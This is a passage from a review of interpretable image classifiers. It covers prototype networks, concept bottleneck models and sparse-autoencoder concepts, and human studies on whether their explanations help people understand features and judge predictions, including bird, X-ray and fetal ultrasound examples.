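Participants in the 2023 study correctly predicted ProtoPNet's decision from its explanation 96.0% of the time, but they could do this without judging whether any of the patches looked alike. The test showed them the ten strongest prototypes, each with its class number and relative similarity score, so they could work out the answer by seeing which class had the most evidence.

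In a smaller study, *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2022) tested with 15 people whether prototypes help to identify the class, using ten classes of everyday photographs. Only 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20% of ProtoTree's counted as totally useful. People could still name the class from a full set of ProtoPNet prototypes 98% of the time, so a few good ones were enough. These figures don't measure whether matched image parts look alike either, since a prototype showing the background behind a snowmobile may be of little use even if the network always matches it with a similar background.

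Sinhamahapatra and colleagues also trained both networks on computer-generated scenes of simple shapes, where what a good prototype would show is obvious. Some ProtoPNet prototypes combined parts of a cube and a cone, and all the prototypes for one class lay on the background, yet the network was accurate. In ProtoTree, a prototype showing the edges of a cube matched a sphere.

### Birds explained with cars

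Networks like these can classify well without sensible prototypes. Baniecki and Biecek (2025) give the most extreme demonstration in *Birds look like cars*. They trained ProtoViT, a later prototype network with a vision transformer backbone, on birds. They then replaced its prototypes with the most similar features they could find in photographs of cars and readjusted the last layer's weights. They did the same with photographs of bird species the network had not learned to name. The table shows accuracy on the original 200 species.

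| Backbone | Original prototypes (%) | Birds of other species (%) | Cars (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5 | 79.7 | 77.8 |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1 | 84.2 | 83.6 |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2 | 85.6 | 85.7 |

With the best backbone, explaining birds by their resemblance to cars lowered accuracy by 1.5 points. In one explanation, the strongest evidence that a bird was a least auklet, a small seabird, was the similarity between its eye and a headlight, which scored 3.23 out of a possible 4.

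A network can locate an image among its features by measuring how similar it is to many reference points. A surveyor can fix the position of a house in the same way, by measuring its distance from a few landmarks, which don't have to be houses. The network's last layer then learns which combinations of similarities go with which species. Neither step uses the pictures attached to the reference points.

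High accuracy is therefore no evidence that a network's prototypes resemble the image parts it matches them with. The analysis doesn't show that the original bird prototypes were equally meaningless, since Baniecki and Biecek chose the cars deliberately and had to adjust the network to them. Some of the matches also had a visible basis, such as a black wing matched with a black car door, though Baniecki and Biecek warn that people readily find such resemblances once they look for them. Prototypes from other bird species may therefore be more worrying than those from cars, because few people would notice that a plausible wing belonged to the wrong species.

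### Showing several patches

A single patch doesn't show which of its properties matter. A match with a red throat could depend on the colour, the shape or the feathers around it. *This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) presents ProtoConcepts, in which a prototype is a ball in the feature space instead of a single point. All patches inside the ball get the same similarity score, so a program can display any of the training patches in it, and the reader can look for what they share. For a male ruby-throated hummingbird, ProtoPNet's single patch suggested that the red throat was decisive, while the patches from ProtoConcepts suggested a broader pattern that included the grey head and where it joins the body.

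The network's accuracy stayed about the same. Ma and colleagues then showed people explanations for the network's two most likely classes, without the probabilities, and asked which one it had chosen. People were right 62.1% of the time with ProtoConcepts and 51.5% with ProtoPNet (guessing would give 50%), a statistically significant difference (p = 0.003). Davoodi and colleagues' participants did far better with ProtoPNet, but they had similarity scores and weren't choosing between the network's top two classes. Ma and colleagues' result suggests that several patches convey more than a single patch, but it doesn't show that people found the matches more alike.

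### Purer prototypes and feedback from users

PIP-Net changes how the network learns similarity. It has no separate prototype vectors and no projection step, so nobody can swap its prototypes for cars in the same way. Instead, each number in a feature vector stands for one prototype, and the numbers for each patch add up to 1. During training, the network sees two altered versions of the same image, and the loss for a pair of corresponding patches $z'$ and $z''$ is

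$$\mathcal{L}_A = -\log(z' \cdot z'')$$

With two prototypes, if both versions of a patch give (0.9, 0.1), the loss is 0.20. If one gives (0.9, 0.1) and the other (0.1, 0.9), the loss is 1.71. The network therefore learns to assign both versions to the same prototype. The designers choose alterations that leave the content recognisable, which adds a little human judgement to the training. This training addresses the failure in the compression experiment, where a change people barely noticed destroyed the match.

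The effect shows in purity, the part-consistency score described earlier. *Personalized Interpretability* (Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, 2025) lists purity scores on bird photographs of 0.44 for ProtoPNet, 0.13 for ProtoTree and 0.63 for PIP-Net, all with a ResNet-50 backbone, and 0.84 for PIP-Net with a ConvNeXt backbone. ProtoTree's low score fits what people said in the 2023 study, that its prototypes looked sensible alone but matched the wrong things.

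Michalski and colleagues' method, YoursProtoP, lets a user correct a PIP-Net prototype that mixes two things, such as heads and wings. The user sorts the prototype's patches into two groups. The program then duplicates the prototype and trains one copy on each group, while the rest of the backbone stays fixed.

Fifty-four people took part in the test, 18 for each of three collections of photographs. Each person saw the ten prototypes that a program had flagged as the most inconsistent. The table shows how many of these prototypes they agreed were inconsistent, how many of the split prototypes they found more consistent, and how often they agreed on the sorting.

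| Photographs | Judged inconsistent (%) | More consistent after the split (%) | Agreement between users (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 91.7 | 88.3 | 89 |
| Cars | 86.1 | 84.2 | 87 |
| Pets | 70.6 | 80.4 | 50 |

The improvement is encouraging, but people rated splits they had just made themselves and saw only the worst prototypes. Michalski and colleagues also report that when the program made the splits automatically, without users' labels, purity rose from 0.84 to 0.90 on the bird photographs with no loss of accuracy. On the cartoon birds of FunnyBirds, accuracy fell as the number of splits increased.

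Michalski and colleagues suggest that agreement on pets was low because those prototypes mixed more than two things, so there was no obvious way to sort them into two groups. A network can't match everyone's sense of what looks alike if people group the same patches differently, though it can be adjusted to suit one person.

### The heatmap, the data or the architecture

Some matches look wrong to people only because the heatmap highlights the wrong part of the image. Each of ProtoPNet's 49 feature vectors depends on an area of the photograph much larger than its cell in the grid, so an enlarged heatmap can mark the wrong pixels. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, describe tests that separate this fault from faults in the network. They add noise outside the highlighted area and measure how much the similarity score changes.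 A large change means that the highlighted area left out something the match depends on. They also change the whole image slightly, for example in brightness or sharpness, and a large change in the score here means that the prototype itself is unstable.

Schlinge and colleagues use Prototypical Relevance Propagation, which traces the similarity score back through the network to the pixels, instead of enlarging the heatmap. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues found that this method gave more precise pictures but didn't always make them easier to understand. For a red-breasted merganser, a duck, it highlighted the beak when the prototype showed the back of the head.

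Better heatmaps would probably raise the share of matches that people accept, but heatmap errors could not have caused two of the problems. Hoffmann and colleagues' noise changed the similarity scores, and the networks that relied on compression marks stopped classifying about a third of the test images correctly when the marks disappeared.

The training data clearly caused the compression failure. Training would also have rewarded an ordinary classifier for using the compression marks, and compressing images at random removed most of the problem. But the failure was invisible because ProtoPNet's explanation pairs two patches without showing which property they share, so a match based on compression marks looks just like a match based on feathers.

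The main fault therefore seems to lie in the architecture and the way it is usually trained. ProtoPNet makes the comparison visible, but an opaque backbone determines what counts as similar, and training rewards any measure of similarity that separates the classes. PIP-Net achieves higher purity with a different training loss, which suggests that the fault is in the original design rather than in prototypes in general. Its backbone also matters, as the increase from 0.63 to 0.84 shows. Higher purity doesn't mean that the parts look alike, however, because two wings can look quite different. Davoodi and colleagues did not include PIP-Net in their comparison.

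## Whether people can tell what an internal feature represents

A prototype is an unlabeled picture, so the reader has to guess which property of the patch matters. In a concept bottleneck model, each unit has a name but no picture to illustrate it. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained such models to identify 200 bird species and to grade arthritis in knee X-rays.

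A network $g$ first estimates a list of concepts from the image $x$. For birds, these are 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. A second, smaller network $f$ then predicts the label from those estimates alone, so the output is $f(g(x))$. A user can change an estimate and see how the prediction changes. For example, a radiologist who realises that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can correct that value and get a new grade.

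Koh and colleagues trained the two networks in several ways. In independent training, $g$ learns from human concept labels, and $f$ learns to predict the label from the true concepts. Joint training adjusts both networks at once to reduce

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \lambda\sum_j \mathcal{L}_{\text{concept } j}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count. In 2020 the joint model named 80.1% of the birds correctly, compared with 82.5% for an ordinary network, and it was wrong about only 3% of the attributes.

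### More information than the name suggests

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found that a joint model's units can contain information beyond the concepts they are meant to represent. They trained joint models to grade the knee X-rays with only one concept in the bottleneck, repeating this for each of ten concepts. For comparison, they also predicted the grade from the true value of the same concept. The joint models had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, compared with 0.59 to 0.80 for predictions from the true values. Since the joint models were more accurate than predictions from the concept's true value, the unit must have carried other information about the grade.

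A concept score can carry more than whether a concept is present, because it is a number on a continuous scale. Suppose any score above 0.5 means "bone spur present". Joint training could give mild cases 0.6 and severe cases 0.9. Both count as "present", but $f$ can recover the severity from the score, which researchers call leakage. Independent training largely avoided leakage because it did not use the grades to train $g$.

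Another remedy is to round each score to 0 or 1 before passing it to $f$. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) changes the training instead. An ordinary concept model must predict the concept from the unit, but the unit can also hold other information. The modified model must also predict the unit from the concept, which discourages that extra information.

Leakage isn't inevitable. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for it by shuffling the concept labels between images and retraining the model. The shuffled labels carry no information about the images, so a model that relies on their meaning should do no better than guessing. The paper's new model showed no sign of leakage in this test or in another that compared its concept estimates with the true values.

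### Wrong concepts, right species

A model can also classify well using the wrong concepts. In *Clarity*, Panousis and Marcos (2026) tested models that replace human concept labels with CLIP's scores for how well each attribute's name fits a photograph. On bird attributes, these scores were little better than guessing (an AUC of 0.565), yet one model built on them named 83.2% of the birds correctly. It used about 51 of 312 attributes per photograph, and human annotators marked only 15% of those as present. Two example photographs had 28 and 30 attributes present, so attributes picked at random would be right about 9% of the time.

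The classifier's output does not depend on the names attached to the scores. Likewise, a prototype network can identify birds by their similarity to cars. The best model trained on human concept labels used about 11 attributes per photograph, and 54% of them were correct. Its classification accuracy was 77.5%.

People can notice when a model uses wrong attributes. Fifty participants saw the attributes that various models had used to classify a photograph and judged whether the classification was correct. Their trust in a model correlated strongly (0.94) with the share of its attributes that were right.

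### Right concept, wrong part of the image

A unit that gives the right answer for the wrong reason is much harder to notice. Margeloiu and colleagues used attribution maps to see which pixels affected the prediction of each bird attribute. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg colour" missed the leg. This happened with independent training too, so leakage can't be the full explanation. Margeloiu and colleagues acknowledge that post-hoc methods like these maps may suit concept models poorly.

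The bird labels are a likely cause. Because the original annotations were noisy, Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same attributes. If most crows in the data had black wings, they labeled every crow as having them, even in photographs that didn't show the wings. Anything that identifies a crow then predicts the "black wings" label perfectly, so training doesn't push the unit to respond to the wing rather than the beak.

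Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, tested this explanation with pictures of three playing cards. The concepts were the individual cards, and the label was the type of poker hand. When the cards appeared in many combinations, 70% to 80% of the positive attribution for most concepts fell on the correct card, compared with the third expected from an even spread. In another version, each type of hand always contained the same three cards, and the attribution maps for most concepts did not single out the right card. The two and four of hearts, for example, appeared only together, so the model had no way to learn which was which. The four of clubs appeared in two different hands, and its map marked the right card.

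The models in this last version still predicted their concepts with 99.99% accuracy. A unit can therefore predict its concept almost perfectly on test images that resemble the training images while responding to something other than the concept. Varied data may not always prevent this, since *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) reports that concept units can depend on irrelevant parts of an image even when the data contain no shortcuts.

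Experts can also approve a feature's name without knowing whether the feature responds to what it names. In *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection*, Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025) built a model for chest X-rays around 17 concepts, such as "mass" and "nodule", from a radiologist's list. Each explanation consisted of the two highest-scoring concepts. A radiologist rated the explanations for 60 X-rays and found them fully relevant for all 20 healthy scans and most of the 40 cancerous ones, a much better result than for maps from Grad-CAM. The ratings show that the words fitted the X-rays, but not that the "mass" unit responded to the mass, because the explanations gave no location for the radiologist to check.

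### Attaching pictures to the names

*Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to make such checks possible. The model splits an image into parts and compares each part with learned prototypes. Each prototype has a picture and a list of concepts, and the image part takes on the concepts of the prototype it matches. A table shows every prototype next to its concepts. For example, "blue" means that some part of the image is similar enough to one of the prototypes listed as blue.

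Two steps keep a prototype from encoding more than its picture shows. The network turns each prototype into an image, then recomputes the prototype's features from that image, which removes any information the picture doesn't contain. It also rounds each concept's value to 0 or 1, which prevents the kind of leakage in the bone-spur example.

The table compares this model with an ordinary concept bottleneck model on three datasets: pairs of coloured digits to add up, celebrity faces and birds. Concept accuracy here gives equal weight to images with and without each concept.

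| Images | Concepts, ordinary (%) | Concepts, with prototypes (%) | Labels, ordinary (%) | Labels, with prototypes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 99.2 | 99.2 | 99.6 | 99.7 |
| Faces | 81.3 | 78.5 | 84.0 | 83.0 |
| Birds | 89.9 | 90.0 | 63.6 | 63.4 |

The visible prototypes therefore reduce accuracy only slightly, and they also let people correct the model. When trained on digits with some wrong labels, the model learned errors such as a prototype that looked like a 1 but had the concept "5". Correcting the concepts of such prototypes raised concept accuracy from 92.8% to 97.8%, and removing the faulty prototypes raised it from 92.9% to 96.9%.

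The approach works best when the parts are clear. For birds, Colamonaco and colleagues treated the whole photograph as a single part, so a prototype for "black wings" shows an entire bird. A reader can see that the bird has black wings but can't tell whether the model used them, which was the original problem. Like ProtoPNet, the model still relies on a neural network to decide which part resembles which prototype. However, training pushes it towards prototypes that match the part pixel by pixel, which should bring its matches closer to visual resemblance. Colamonaco and colleagues say the concepts are clearly recognisable in their example prototypes, but this is their own judgement.

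### Finding concepts inside a B-cos network

All these models need someone to choose the concepts in advance. Researchers can instead train an ordinary classifier and look for concepts in the features it has learned. These concepts may not match individual channels, which are the numbers that a layer computes at each position. A network can represent more concepts than it has channels by using a different combination of channels for each concept, and a single channel then responds to several unrelated things.

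A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these combinations. It is a small network that learns a long list of patterns, far more than there are channels, and rewrites each set of features as a mixture of just a few of them. For features $x$, it computes

$$u = \text{ReLU}(Wx), \qquad x \approx uV$$

where each row of $V$ is a pattern and $u$ says how much of each pattern to use. In the common "top-$k$" version, only the $k$ largest values in $u$ are kept and the rest become zero.

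For example, suppose a layer with two channels has to represent three things: wheels as (1, 0), beaks as (0, 1) and fur as (0.6, 0.8). A patch of fur might produce the features (3, 4), and a wheel might produce (3, 0). The first channel is 3 in both cases, so nobody could tell fur from a wheel by looking at that channel alone. An autoencoder with these three patterns scores the fur patch 3 for wheels, 4 for beaks and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 for fur. If it keeps only the highest score, it describes the patch as 5 units of fur, and 5 × (0.6, 0.8) reproduces (3, 4) exactly.

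Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, inserted sparse autoencoders into trained B-cos networks, whose design makes each layer's output a sum of weighted inputs. The later layers receive only the autoencoder's reconstruction, so the network has to make its prediction from the concepts. The autoencoder has no biases, which gives two exact sums:

$$\text{logit} = \sum_k \text{contribution of concept } k, \qquad \text{concept activation} = \sum_i \text{contribution of pixel } i$$

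An explanation can measure how much a concept contributed and show where in the image it came from. In one photograph of a school bus, a "yellow" concept contributed 4.3% of the logit. In another case, the network mistook basketball for volleyball. The ordinary B-cos maps didn't explain the mistake, but the concepts showed that the ball, jerseys and players' limbs had counted towards both sports.

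Each autoencoder had 8,192 or 16,384 possible concepts and mostly used 16 or 32 of them at each position. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than 3% in every network and layer tested. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also deleted concepts in order of their contributions, and the logit fell faster than when they ordered the concepts by other measures of importance. The contributions therefore add up and also give some information about the effects of interventions.

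A few concepts were active in every image, and deleting them from an early layer made accuracy collapse. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues think these concepts represent the average features of all images. They are important to the computation, but a reader cannot use them to understand why one image differs from another.

### Exact maps of unreadable channels

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, to test whether a concept responds to similar things in different images. They averaged DINOv2's features over the pixels that a concept's map highlights, then compared these averages between images. They subtracted the result for random maps, so a score of 0 means no more consistency than chance. In the last block of a B-cos ResNet-50, the raw channels scored 0.09 on average and the autoencoder's concepts scored 0.37.

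Thirty-eight volunteers then rated concepts and channels from a B-cos DenseNet-121. The study used 200 randomly chosen autoencoder concepts and 60 randomly chosen channels, half from an early layer and half from a late one. For each, participants saw the ten images that activated it most and rated from 1 to 5 how interpretable and consistent it was. They rated the autoencoder's concepts far above the channels in both layers. For late-layer concepts, every participant's ratings correlated positively with the consistency score, and for 20 of the 38 the correlation was above 0.7. This gives some support for using DINOv2 to score consistency.

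The channels also came with exact pixel maps, so faithfulness can't explain the difference. B-cos training had produced channels with maps that were faithful to the network, but people often couldn't tell what the channels represented. Böhle and colleagues had found channels that responded to wheels, faces and eyes, but had selected these from the most active channels. The random sample suggests that such channels are not typical.

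Participants saw some concepts with the maps and others without them. The maps raised ratings of early-layer concepts by about half a point on average. A concept for upward curves gained 2.5 points, presumably because photographs that share a curve may have nothing else in common. However, this comparison seems to cover only concepts that had scored 2.5 or less without maps. Some of those would probably have scored higher a second time even without maps, because low ratings are partly due to chance.

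The study doesn't show how much the B-cos design contributed, since it didn't include an autoencoder on an ordinary network. Some of the autoencoder's concepts also got low ratings. The ratings measure whether people feel they understand a concept, and people can feel that way when they don't understand it.

### Asking people to point and describe

In May 2026, Colin and colleagues tested more directly whether people can understand internal features, using six vision transformers, none of them inherently interpretable. Two, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, learned from class labels. The other four were foundation models, which are trained for general use. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP learned from images paired with text.

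Colin and colleagues extracted features from each model with a sparse autoencoder and selected those that mattered most for classifying the same 559 ImageNet photographs. For each feature, participants saw a synthetic image designed to activate it, nine photographs that activated it strongly, and heatmaps showing where it responded. They then either clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new photograph, or described the feature in a sentence and rated their confidence. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

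Earlier studies asked people which of two new images would activate a feature. Colin and colleagues showed that people can do this partly by elimination. When they replaced the most informative example images with nearly uninformative ones, participants still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a ViT-B/32, compared with 83% and 80% with the original examples. Scores were higher for the ResNet-50 in both conditions, but the informative examples improved them more for the ViT-B/32.

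The clicking task has no wrong image to eliminate. To score a click, Colin and colleagues find what share $p$ of the photograph's pixels have a lower heatmap value than the clicked one. They do the same for the heatmap's mean value to get $p_\mu$, then compute

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

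Suppose the mean is at percentile 0.70. A click at 0.85 is halfway between the mean and the top, so it scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15/0.30 = 0.75. A click at 0.35 scores 0.25.

A click on a pixel of average heat scores 0.5. Colin and colleagues call this the chance level, but random clicks in this example would average 0.40, because 70% of the pixels are below the mean heat.

The table shows each model's median click score, multiplied by 100, and the results of the description task. Plausibility is how well a description fits the image regions that activate the feature, as measured by CLIP (chance level 0.19). Agreement is how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were.

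| Model | Click score | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, supervised | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, supervised | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

The supervised ViT-B beat all four foundation models, which are about its size, on clicks, plausibility and agreement. Its lead on clicks depends partly on how the heatmaps were made. Colin and colleagues made them with RISE, a post-hoc method. When they rescored the same clicks using heatmaps from another method, ViT-B still came first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell behind both DINOv3 and CLIP. The supervised models may also have had an advantage because the features were chosen for their importance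 in classification, the task these models were trained for.

People's confidence was a poor guide to how well they understood the features. They were most confident about DINOv2's features, yet DINOv2 ranked last on clicks and agreement. This is a reason to be cautious about studies that only ask for ratings, including the one on FaCT.

Accuracy on ImageNet didn't predict how well people understood a model's features either. The best predictor was locality, meaning how far a feature's heatmap concentrates on a few pixels. Colin and colleagues measured it with

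$$H = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \|x\|_1/\|x\|_2}{\sqrt{n} - 1}$$

where $n$ is the number of pixels, $\|x\|_1$ is the sum of the heatmap's values and $\|x\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. With four pixels, $H$ is 0 if all are equally hot, about 0.59 if two are equally hot and the others are cold, and 1 if only one is hot. Across the six models, locality had a rank correlation of 0.91 with click scores and 0.99 with plausibility. A feature that responds to a small area gives people something definite to point at or name.

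Models whose broad similarity judgements matched people's also had more understandable features, as noted in the first section. That link was significant on one dataset of human judgements but not on another, and it was not clear for finer similarity judgements. Six models are also too few to tell whether local features or human-like grouping explains why some models' features are easier to understand, because the same models may have both.

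These results provide a baseline for inherently interpretable networks, but researchers have yet to test those networks the same way. FaCT would be a natural candidate because it already uses autoencoder concepts and has a version built on a small vision transformer. Its exact pixel maps could replace the RISE heatmaps. Comparing it with an ordinary transformer of the same size, with the same kind of autoencoder, would show whether the B-cos design makes concepts easier to understand than the autoencoder alone does.

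## Whether the explanations help people judge predictions

An explanation helps people judge a network's predictions if it leads them to accept the correct ones and reject the wrong ones. A plausible explanation may not do this, since it can make a wrong prediction as easy to accept as a correct one. People can also understand what the network's features represent and still not know when to believe its predictions.

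Convincing explanations could make people worse at judging a network's predictions. Suppose a network is right about 80 of 100 scans. A doctor who sees only its predictions rejects 10 of the 20 wrong ones and, by mistake, 5 of the 80 correct ones, so 85 of the doctor's decisions are right. If the doctor also sees explanations and finds them convincing, the doctor might trust the network more and reject only 4 of the wrong predictions and 2 of the correct ones. The doctor would then accept 16 wrong predictions instead of 10, and 82 decisions would be right. This could happen even with faithful explanations, because the evidence behind a wrong prediction can look reasonable.

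### Believing wrong predictions

In the 2022 version of *HIVE*, Kim and colleagues directly measured how useful explanations are to people. They ran 19 studies, each with 50 people recruited online, most of whom knew little about machine learning. The studies tested Grad-CAM maps of an ordinary network and the built-in explanations of BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. They used all four methods to explain bird species classifications, and Grad-CAM and BagNet for ImageNet classifications as well.

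In the agreement task, participants saw a photograph with one prediction and its explanation, and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the distinction task, they saw four predictions for the same photograph, each with an explanation, and chose the correct one. Kim and colleagues hid the class names because someone who saw "goldfinch" next to a picture of a goldfinch could have answered without looking at the explanation.

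The table shows how often participants believed the bird predictions in the agreement task. The last column is the difference between the other two.

| Explanation | Correct predictions believed (%) | Wrong predictions believed (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4 | 67.2 | 5.2 |
| BagNet | 75.6 | 57.6 | 18.0 |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2 | 53.6 | 19.6 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0 | 62.8 | 3.2 |

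With every method, participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for what one has already been told. However, they did not test a group without explanations, because people who saw neither class names nor explanations would have had no basis for judging. Such a group would still have shown how often people believe predictions by default. If people believe about 60% of predictions anyway, the explanations did not cause the misplaced trust, though they did little to reduce it.

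The difference column is less affected by this, because a general willingness to believe raises both rates. By that measure, BagNet and ProtoPNet gave people some help with birds, and Grad-CAM and ProtoTree gave them very little. On ImageNet, however, Grad-CAM helped more than BagNet, with a difference of 15.6 points compared with 1.6. So neither Grad-CAM nor BagNet was reliably better at exposing errors.

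Doctors also accept wrong predictions that come with explanations. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians and found that 50% trusted false diagnoses across the explanation methods tested, while 88% agreed that it was important for AI to explain a diagnosis. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found over-reliance or similar biases in 3 of the 11 studies that examined whether clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence. These biases appeared particularly when explanations seemed very reassuring or clinicians were short of time.

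### Choosing among four predictions

Kim and colleagues treated the distinction task as their main test because participants find it harder to go along with one explanation when they have to compare four. For Grad-CAM and BagNet, they also asked participants which of the four classes the network had predicted. The table shows the results for birds, where guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Explanation | Found the correct class, network right (%) | Found the correct class, network wrong (%) | Found the network's choice, network right (%) | Found the network's choice, network wrong (%) |
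|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 71.2 | 26.4 | 69.2 | 53.6 |
| BagNet | 45.6 | 32.0 | 50.4 | 30.0 |
| ProtoPNet | 54.5 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| ProtoTree | 33.8 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

When the network was right, the post-hoc maps helped people more than any of the built-in explanations. When it was wrong, people with Grad-CAM did hardly better than guessing. They identified the network's choice about twice as often as the correct class. Grad-CAM therefore seems to have shown people which class the network favoured, and this helps them identify the correct class only when the network is right.

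If a network were right 80% of the time, participants choosing at the Grad-CAM rates would be right about 62 times in 100. Someone who always accepted the network's first choice would be right 80 times. Participants couldn't do this because they weren't told which prediction the network ranked first, but users of a real system normally know.

BagNet's results are more surprising, because its heatmaps determine its predictions, and participants could have found the network's choice by picking the reddest map. When the network was right, they chose its answer only half the time. Kim and colleagues conclude that the maps for the leading classes look alike to people. A small difference between two totals can decide the prediction, and adding up many small coloured regions by eye is difficult, so even an exact explanation can leave people unsure which answer it supports.

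For ProtoTree, participants saw the tree's path up to the last two decisions and made those themselves by judging whether a prototype was present in the photograph. To follow the tree to the right species, their judgements of resemblance had to match the network's. This helps explain their low score, because people's similarity ratings hardly correlated with the network's (0.06). For ProtoPNet, the correlations were −0.25 in the distinction task and −0.52 in the agreement task, and neither was significant.

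Participants were right 86.5% of the time about a simple example tree, so the tree itself doesn't seem to have been the obstacle. In another version of the agreement task, Kim and colleagues asked people to mark the first step of ProtoTree's reasoning that they disagreed with. These participants judged 52.8% of the predictions correctly, which was not significantly better than guessing.

### Tidy maps and stated preferences

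Kim and colleagues tested whether Grad-CAM maps that cover the object more closely are more helpful, scoring the maps in three ways, including the pointing game and the overlap between the map and the object. The scores had almost no correlation with participants' confidence in the predictions and no meaningful relationship with their choices in the distinction task. This makes sense for birds, because a map for the wrong species can cover the bird just as well as a map for the right one.

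Looking for the map that best covered the object may have slightly misled people. On ImageNet, Kim and colleagues repeated the distinction task after telling participants what the photograph showed. When the network was right, participants' accuracy fell from 51.2% to 49.2% with Grad-CAM and from 38.4% to 34.8% with BagNet. The researchers suggest that participants who knew the object may have chosen maps by how well they covered it.

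Participants still wanted explanations. Kim and colleagues asked them how much more accurate a network without explanations would have to be before they would use it instead. The average answer was 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, 8.2 for medium-risk uses such as automatic grocery checkout, and 10.9 for high-risk uses such as driving. People therefore valued explanations most where errors are most dangerous, although the explanations had not reliably helped them find errors. The questions were hypothetical, so nobody had to deal with the extra errors of a less accurate system.

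Participants also rated their own understanding of the method on a five-point scale. The average was 3.7 after they read a description of the method and 3.8 after they did the task. It fell to 3.5 once they learned their scores. Some wrote that they had expected to do better.

### What HIVE can't compare

The scores can't be used to rank the four methods fairly, because Kim and colleagues adapted the task to each one. They had to simplify the prototype explanations heavily. For ProtoPNet, they showed mainly the matches between prototypes and image regions. Pilot participants found ProtoTree's full decision process overwhelming. The simplified versions were easier to read but left out the kind of detail that helped Davoodi's participants predict ProtoPNet's decisions.

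The participants were also not the people who would use such a system. A birdwatcher might notice that a highlighted wing bar rules out a species, but most of these participants could only judge whether two patches looked alike. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a better test would involve experts doing their real work.

*Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) adapted both of HIVE's tasks to newer networks in a pilot with 33 people, who each saw four kinds of explanation, including Grad-CAM and ProtoViT. Because the same people judged every method, differences between groups of participants could not bias the comparison. But the pilot collected only 99 answers per method in each task. A score near 50% would be uncertain by about 10 percentage points in either direction, so only large differences between methods would be detectable.

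### Estimating the age of a fetus

Few studies have tested prototype networks with clinicians. *Deep Prototype Learning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) examined 101 papers that use prototypes in medical imaging. Of these, 26 offered explanations made of image parts or whole cases, and only one compared clinicians' decisions with and without them. That paper was *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), in which nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar estimated gestational age (how far a pregnancy has progressed) from ultrasound images of the fetal head.

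Each clinician went through three stages of 65 images each, at least a day apart. They first worked alone, then saw a network's predictions, and finally saw its explanations as well. The network was a version of ProtoPNet that assigned each image to an age range of about two weeks. Each explanation showed up to four prototypes, with heatmaps. The prototypes shown accounted for an average of 80% of the evidence behind a prediction.

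To measure how far the predictions influenced the clinicians, Nicolson and colleagues used the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{first estimate} - \text{later estimate}}{\text{first estimate} - \text{network's estimate}}$$

If a clinician first estimates 20 weeks, the network predicts 24 and the clinician then changes the estimate to 23, the weight is (20 − 23)/(20 − 24) = 0.75. The weight is 0 if the clinician ignored the network and 1 if the clinician copied it.

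They also measured appropriate reliance, which means that a clinician moves towards the network's estimate when it is closer to the truth than the clinician's first estimate, and doesn't otherwise. The table shows the averages.

| | Alone | With predictions | With predictions and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error (days) | 23.5 | 15.7 | 14.3 |
| Estimates within the network's range (%) | 35 | 70 | 73 |
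| Weight of advice | – | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Appropriate reliance (%) | – | 65.8 | 69.2 |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |

The predictions reduced the error by 7.8 days, and the explanations reduced it by another 1.4. Only the first reduction was statistically significant, but ten clinicians may have been too few to reveal a real effect of the explanations. The 95% confidence interval for that effect, calculated from the ten individual changes, runs from a reduction in error of about 4.5 days to an increase of 1.7 days. Practice could also have contributed to the 1.4-day reduction, because every clinician saw the explanations last.

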